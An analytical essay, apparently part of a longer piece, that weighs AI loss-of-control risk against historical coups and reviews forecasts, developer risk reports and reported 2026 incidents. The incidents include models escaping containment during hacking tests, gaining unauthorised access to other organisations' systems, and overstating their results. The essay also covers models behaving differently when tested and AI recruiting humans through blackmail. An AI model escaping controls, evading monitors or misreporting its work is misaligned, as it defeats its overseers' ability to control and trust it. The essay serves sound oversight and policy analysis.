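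The Wagner Group was a private army that the Russian state used in Ukraine, Syria and Africa. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered groups like it to sign contracts that would have put them under its control. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, responded by seizing the Russian army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sending a column to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. His men shot down several military aircraft on the way. He called off the march within a day in return for a promise of safety, and died in a plane crash two months later.

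Hardly any regular troops joined Prigozhin, and Wagner relied on the state for money and ammunition. Vladimir Putin had armed a dangerous subordinate but, like Antonescu with Sima, had not given him control of the army. But hardly anyone stopped the Wagner column on the road. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the heads of the defence ministry and the army, not the president, and a man with larger aims might not have turned back.

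### What an incumbent's confidence is worth

The second premise is true of only some of the incumbents who lost. Papen overestimated his control over Hitler. Kerensky was also overconfident, but he lost mainly because he had so few soldiers, and Zinoviev protected Stalin even after complaining privately about Stalin's dictatorship. If incumbents who see clearly also lose, that shouldn't reassure AI developers, but it weakens the case for distrusting the developers' judgment in particular.

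The conclusion depends on whether confident incumbents lose control more often than doubtful ones. We can't learn this by studying only the losers, as the invented table at the start showed. Confident incumbents could even have a lower risk. If one incumbent in ten loses control, and half of the losers and 90% of the others were confident, a confident incumbent's risk is only about 6%.

Nobody has collected the real figures. Given the evidence of overconfidence among students and finance executives, it is unwise to assume that confidence is a good sign. Giving confidence little weight is a sensible default, but that leaves us with only the base rate, which is unknown for AI.

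AI developers are also not uniformly confident. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), by the computer scientist Cal Newport, responds to employees of the AI company Anthropic who had said publicly that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years. People who say this and keep working resemble Zinoviev more than Papen. Zinoviev kept supporting one dangerous colleague because he feared another more.

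### An upstart that its incumbents build

The third premise is the weakest, because AI systems differ from soldiers and politicians in important ways. Developers can, to some extent, inspect a system's internal workings, run identical copies of it through the same crisis a thousand times, and restore it to an earlier state. Al-Salih could do none of this with a mamluk. An AI system also has no regiment, party or home province, and it runs on other people's computers, which need electricity and repairs.

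An AI system may also not want anything. The Mamluks were young men who feared death and enjoyed wealth and rank like anyone else, and their trainers had to work against these motives. A system trained to predict text or write software need not have them.

Miller's answer is that a system can have a reason to seek power without valuing power itself. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to stop it. This holds only for a system that pursues a goal persistently and can plan far enough ahead to see the advantage, but many companies would like to sell capable assistants that fit this description.

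An AI system's lack of an army offers less protection than it seems to. Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred men and recruited most of his army there, from peoples who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. An AI system that could persuade, pay or blackmail people might also recruit humans to fight for it.

Running many copies of one AI model helps its developers, but it would also help copies that worked against them. The copies share the same faults, so a developer who finds a fault in one has found it in all of them, while a fault that goes unnoticed remains in every copy. Human plotters have to guess what the others will do, but copies of a single model might guess correctly because they would tend to reason in the same way. Testing can also miss faults, because a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave better then than at other times.

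Advanced AI differs from these precedents most in how fast and how far it can grow. A mamluk took more than ten years to train and still had only human abilities. Stalin was more capable than Trotsky thought, but the people around him could still understand him. New AI models appear every few months, and there is no obvious reason why their abilities should stop at the level of the people who oversee them. The faster they improve, the less time their overseers have to act on a warning.

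Overseers have better means of control than any sultan had while an AI system is weaker than they are. Those means become less effective as the system improves, especially once developers rely on AI to do the overseeing.

### Masters, servants and economists

Economists call the party that delegates a task the *principal* and the party that carries it out the *agent*, and study what happens when their interests differ. *al-Mamluk Takeover* treats AI alignment as little more than a new name for this old problem. The economist Robin Hanson drew the opposite lesson from the same comparison, arguing that nobody should expect AI agents to ruin the people they work for, because the *agency rents* in the economic literature are modest. An agency rent is what an agent gains by taking advantage of a principal who can't watch closely. If a builder charges $100 for work he would have done for $80, because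 the client doesn't know he would take less, the rent is $20.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that the principal-agent literature could not support Hanson's argument. Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent might do, whereas the fear about AI is that it will do something harmful that nobody had thought of. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract, and their results are sensitive to small changes in the set-up.

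They also asked Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose scenario Hanson was criticising. He answered that the scenario did not require unusually large rents. Ordinary rents could make AI systems rich as a group, he said, and the danger would come later, when they used that wealth to gain influence or in a conflict with humans. Roughly the same thing happened in Egypt, where a grant of land was a reasonable wage for a good officer, but the sultans gave land to so many mamluks that the men who fought for the state also held much of its income.

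Carlier and Davidson are less convincing about enforcement. They expect that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using them. Hugenberg noticed within months that he could not enforce his bargain with Hitler, but by then he could not withdraw from it.

Their main finding counts against both the claim that the principal-agent literature shows AI agents will stay under human control and the claim that they won't because alignment is a principal-agent problem.

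### Keeping power away from capable systems

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against the third premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable. But they argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that capability does not bring power unless people hand it over. They would therefore focus less on making powerful systems harmless and more on keeping systems from becoming powerful.

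They list many ways of doing this. Operators can audit a system before use and monitor it afterwards, give it only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-outs. Simpler and more reliable programs can monitor complicated ones. They also expect companies to test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would never be given an important task.

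The interwar cases mostly support the argument for withholding power from an upstart. Masaryk and Svinhufvud each misjudged one but kept power, because neither let the upstart hold the top office or command the army. Withholding power failed in Italy, where the king would not use the power he had kept.

Giving an AI system more power because it has behaved well is a weaker safeguard. It would catch the paperclip thief, whose fault shows up in small tasks, but not an agent that behaves well until it has something to gain by behaving badly. Stalin was a diligent colleague for years before he took control, and the Mamluks had just saved Egypt when they overthrew its sultan. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading AI models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They point out that defenders can examine a system's internal workings and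 use other AI systems to help.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group that includes Kokotajlo. Its first objection is that people are already handing power over. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption partly because institutions such as hospitals and courts are cautious, but the group argues that the boldest users set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals having any say, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The group worries most about use by governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, a serious gap because command of the army decided so many of the historical cases.

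The group agrees that controls like these are valuable while AI is near human level, but expects them to fail later. It compares them to standard computer security, which keeps out ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. The comparison is fair if AI becomes that capable. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, at least in fields such as political forecasting and persuasion, where they think trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible. The reply is that there is no reason to expect the limit to lie there.

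The two sides also disagree about whether history can be used at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has no useful *reference class*, a set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability. If so, nobody can calculate one from the Mamluks or the conquistadors, and the table of hired forces doesn't supply one. But they also use the history of factory safety, aviation and self-driving cars to argue that society will manage. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, objects to this step. It argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

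The AI Futures Project adds that an unknown risk should not be treated as zero. It cites an early March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the rise in infections, while "base-raters" reasoned that most such scares come to nothing. The base-raters were wrong that time, though the group admits that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. Base rates are a better guide than extrapolation when an upstart resembles earlier ones, but a poor guide when it is growing in a way none of them did.

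### Whether the upstart is coming

Newport rejects an earlier step in the argument. He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build AI too capable for humans to control, that nobody knows how to, and that doing so would still require many key innovations. In his view, the idea that AI will make those innovations by improving itself has been around since the 1960s and lets people avoid the technical details.

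One of his readers replied that at the beginning of 2026 the leading models scored no better than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of reasoning without language, and that by September they had solved it. A single test can't settle what AI will be able to do, but progress like this makes it risky to say that something is many innovations away, because that forecast could prove as wrong as the one that reassured Blockbuster's executives about online rental.

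The argument from precedent also doesn't depend on superintelligence. Cortés was not a superior being, and the Mamluks won because they were good soldiers who stayed united for long enough in a crisis. Newport himself expects serious harm from systems no cleverer than today's. He accuses OpenAI of recklessness in a hacking experiment whose agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and compares it to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one gets through. He blames this on the companies' belief that they are in a race to build the most powerful technology ever. If he is right, the companies have overrated the upstart, which is unusual for incumbents, and this has made them more careless instead of less.

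## What AI developers and governments have expected, and what happened

Newport thinks AI companies overrate what they are building, while others think experts and governments underrate it. Forecasts that give a number and a date can test both views, because nobody can adjust them after the event.

### Forecasts of what AI could do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute's account of the first results, covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by then. Both groups had given low odds to the results AI achieved on four measures of its ability.

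| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 3 in 100,000. But much the same advances produced all of them, so the forecasters made one large error rather than four separate ones.

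The superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Their median forecasts for 2024 were $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, respectively, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Their accuracy had no clear connection with how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run, so the results can't show who is right about that.

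Later forecasts were mostly too low as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he had forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those in September 2026. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

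Scores on a test called *Humanity's Last Exam* show how quickly AI models improved. Phan and colleagues published the test in January 2025, with questions that specialists had written to be too hard for the models of the time, and the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with the help of software tools, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The tools make the two scores slightly hard to compare. Phan and colleagues were less confident that the test would stay hard than its name suggests, since they wrote that models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

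The leaders of AI companies made better predictions than most. Todd found them only a little too optimistic, and thinks anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done pretty well. Sometimes the companies were too cautious. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By the autumn of 2026, AI was solving famous problems in mathematics.

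### Forecasts that were too high

Kokotajlo, who used the conquistadors as a precedent for AI, also helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by the end of 2025 progress on the things they could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Few people outside the field expected anything like 75% of the scenario's pace, so the shortfall is little comfort to sceptics.

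AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists some worse misses. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code by then. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, four had failed. However, the ledger collects the loudest predictions, which are probably less accurate than average.

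Tests of whether AI can do its developers' jobs also gave modest results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two leading models could invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and their write-ups overstated what they had done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the research group that ran both tests. None met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee.

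These results are evidence that AI cannot yet replace the researchers who develop it, but OpenAI had not claimed that it could. Writing for the company in September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but that AI was not yet improving itself without human help.

AI may be speeding up human AI researchers a good deal. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the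 conclusion properly.

The public figures are very uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and that it guessed AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR's estimate from test scores fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to such tests than other developers' models.

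Even specialists had expected AI R&D to accelerate less than it did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Misjudgments of AI's capability have been common, but mostly among people who don't build it. Developers have been roughly right about how fast it improves, with errors in both directions. This is odd for incumbents and slightly worrying for governments, which rely on outside experts to tell them how fast AI is improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Waiting for an upstart to show its strength before acting works only if that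 strength can be measured in time.

### How sure the developers were of their control

Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk that its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". The company still rated the risk very low in February 2026, but raised its rating to low that August in its *Risk Report* (2026).

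No catastrophe has happened, which is consistent with these ratings but also with much higher ones. A company that ran a 2% risk of catastrophe every year would have about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one. The reasons for the ratings are therefore better evidence of the risk than the outcome so far.

Outside reviewers have repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but not with its reasons for them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because it had other evidence about the model. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

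Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) raised more serious concerns in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and non-public examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. Their review was fairly light, and they based it on Anthropic's own report rather than wide access to its data.

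If the reviewers are right, Anthropic was safe in July because its models were still weak, which is roughly why the Weimar elites were safe from Hitler in 1928, when his party had 12 seats. Low risk of this kind is very little evidence that the containment plan works, because nothing has tested the plan much yet. The risk also stays low only while the models are weak, and METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

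Anthropic also has thresholds that should trigger stricter precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The disclosure suggests that Anthropic was not trying to hide the problem, though METR's reviewers would probably have preferred to learn of it in August.

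### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's record is a clearer test because the company described its safeguards shortly before some of them failed. In December 2025, it was already planning as though new models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, Bloomberg reported (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

In the summer of 2026, during the hacking test for which Newport called OpenAI reckless, the company's models got into parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but kept controls meant to isolate them. It acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models got past those controls.

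OpenAI responded quickly. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, it cited the incident and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and tightened the isolation of its research systems. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level and said it needed stronger safeguards.

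On 9 September Lehane listed "stronger isolation for frontier research workloads" among the improvements OpenAI had made. He also promised that the company would slow down or stop when it could not make a system safe enough. Eleven days later a research model gained limited access to the internet from an environment meant to prevent it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a mechanism for stopping the model also failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

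This counts as misjudged control by the standard set out at the beginning, because OpenAI described its safeguards before the failure, had an earlier incident to learn from, and could have waited. The misjudgment was limited, since the company regained control and kept its promise to stop. Unlike Papen, who had only one chance to arrange Hitler's cabinet, OpenAI has now had at least two attempts at isolating its models.

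During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it. It admitted that arguments as rigorous as those in aviation were still an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out the new arrangements. The company's most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and its strongest models keep testing the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

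Stopping a model in 35 seconds helps only if somebody notices the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The first search, of about 141,000 records, found three. Anthropic discovered the fourth in August, while collecting records to share with METR. That incident had happened in January, so the company did not know about it when it published its February risk rating. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

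The Claude incidents are weaker evidence of models defying their developers than they may sound, because the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection and had connected them to the real internet by mistake. But a containment plan has to work even when its operators make mistakes, and Kerensky's plan failed partly because the Cossacks he was relying on did not turn out.

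People outside the companies can't calculate a failure rate from these cases because they don't know how many tests passed without trouble or how many incidents have gone undetected. The January case suggests that some incidents do go undetected.

### How far training reaches

Developers also rely on training models to behave well, as the sultans did with the Mamluks. How well this works depends on whether the good behaviour carries over to situations the training did not include. Anthropic's own researchers have reported mixed results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it on material about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

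Training a model directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. It improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits, which is a reason not to trust any single measure of good behaviour.

By December Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May work showed that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, so the two findings are compatible. But because its researchers have published these concerns, Anthropic can't later say that nobody had imagined the training might fail.

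### What governments have said and done

Governments have published few forecasts of AI, so their record is harder to judge. President Donald Trump's statements varied in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

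In the first remark, he denies that there is a danger to misjudge. In November, he seems instead to be weighing two dangers and to find the upstart worth tolerating because of China. He may have changed his mind or been speaking to different audiences. Speeches are poor evidence of what people believe, as they were for the Centre Party in 1933.

The accord includes something like a containment plan. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline has passed yet. The commitments are voluntary, so they depend on the companies continuing to want them. METR's work at Anthropic also shows that an outside reviewer can find a great deal and then be unable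 to publish it.

The day after the companies signed the accord, METR's president told a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (full text in Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has been much more direct about the danger. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. According to Business Quarter, he has indicated that these principles should come before a British law, although a parliamentary committee asked for one in September.

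This order makes sense because a British law would not bind developers in California or China. But if Burnham is right that the point may be near, negotiations that last through 2027 could finish after it. He recognizes the upstart's capability, but he is exposed to the problem of the ten ministers, each of whom sees the danger and waits for someone else to act first.

### A gamble with poor odds

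The developers' own warnings look more like a knowing gamble than like Papen's confidence. Lehane asked Congress for mandatory rules and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for "extreme caution". Lehane also wrote that models from around the world would increasingly approach the abilities of the leading ones, which implies that one developer stopping on its own would not avert the danger. He said the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some state bills it had not endorsed before. This is a rare public admission by an incumbent that an upstart had grown faster than it expected.

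Companies also have commercial reasons to warn about AI. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound impressive, and strict rules could keep small competitors out. Lehane asked for the rules to apply only to a handful of rich laboratories, which makes the second motive less likely. Private statements would be better evidence, and a few are available. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, some staff guessed that progress had sped up by as much as 12 times. They had no customers to impress there, so at least some insiders seem to believe what their companies say about speed. The polls don't show whether the same people expected to keep control.

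A gamble is easier to defend if the alternatives really are worse. OpenAI's pauses in August and September showed that a developer can stop for a while. A longer stop would probably require its rivals to stop too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised this with his staff in September, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that an agreement may be hard to reach. If each company would pause as long as enough others did, they are in much the same position as the deputies at Vichy, and a credible public commitment by one could matter a great deal. If each would rather carry on while the others paused, a promise by one company would only make it easier for the rest to continue.

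Taking a gamble knowingly doesn't excuse mistakes about particular restraints. Hugenberg knew that Hitler was dangerous but put too much trust in a promise about the cabinet. OpenAI similarly overestimated its repairs, though it knew that its models could get out. The developers also don't know the odds very well. METR's October reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low but were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher one.
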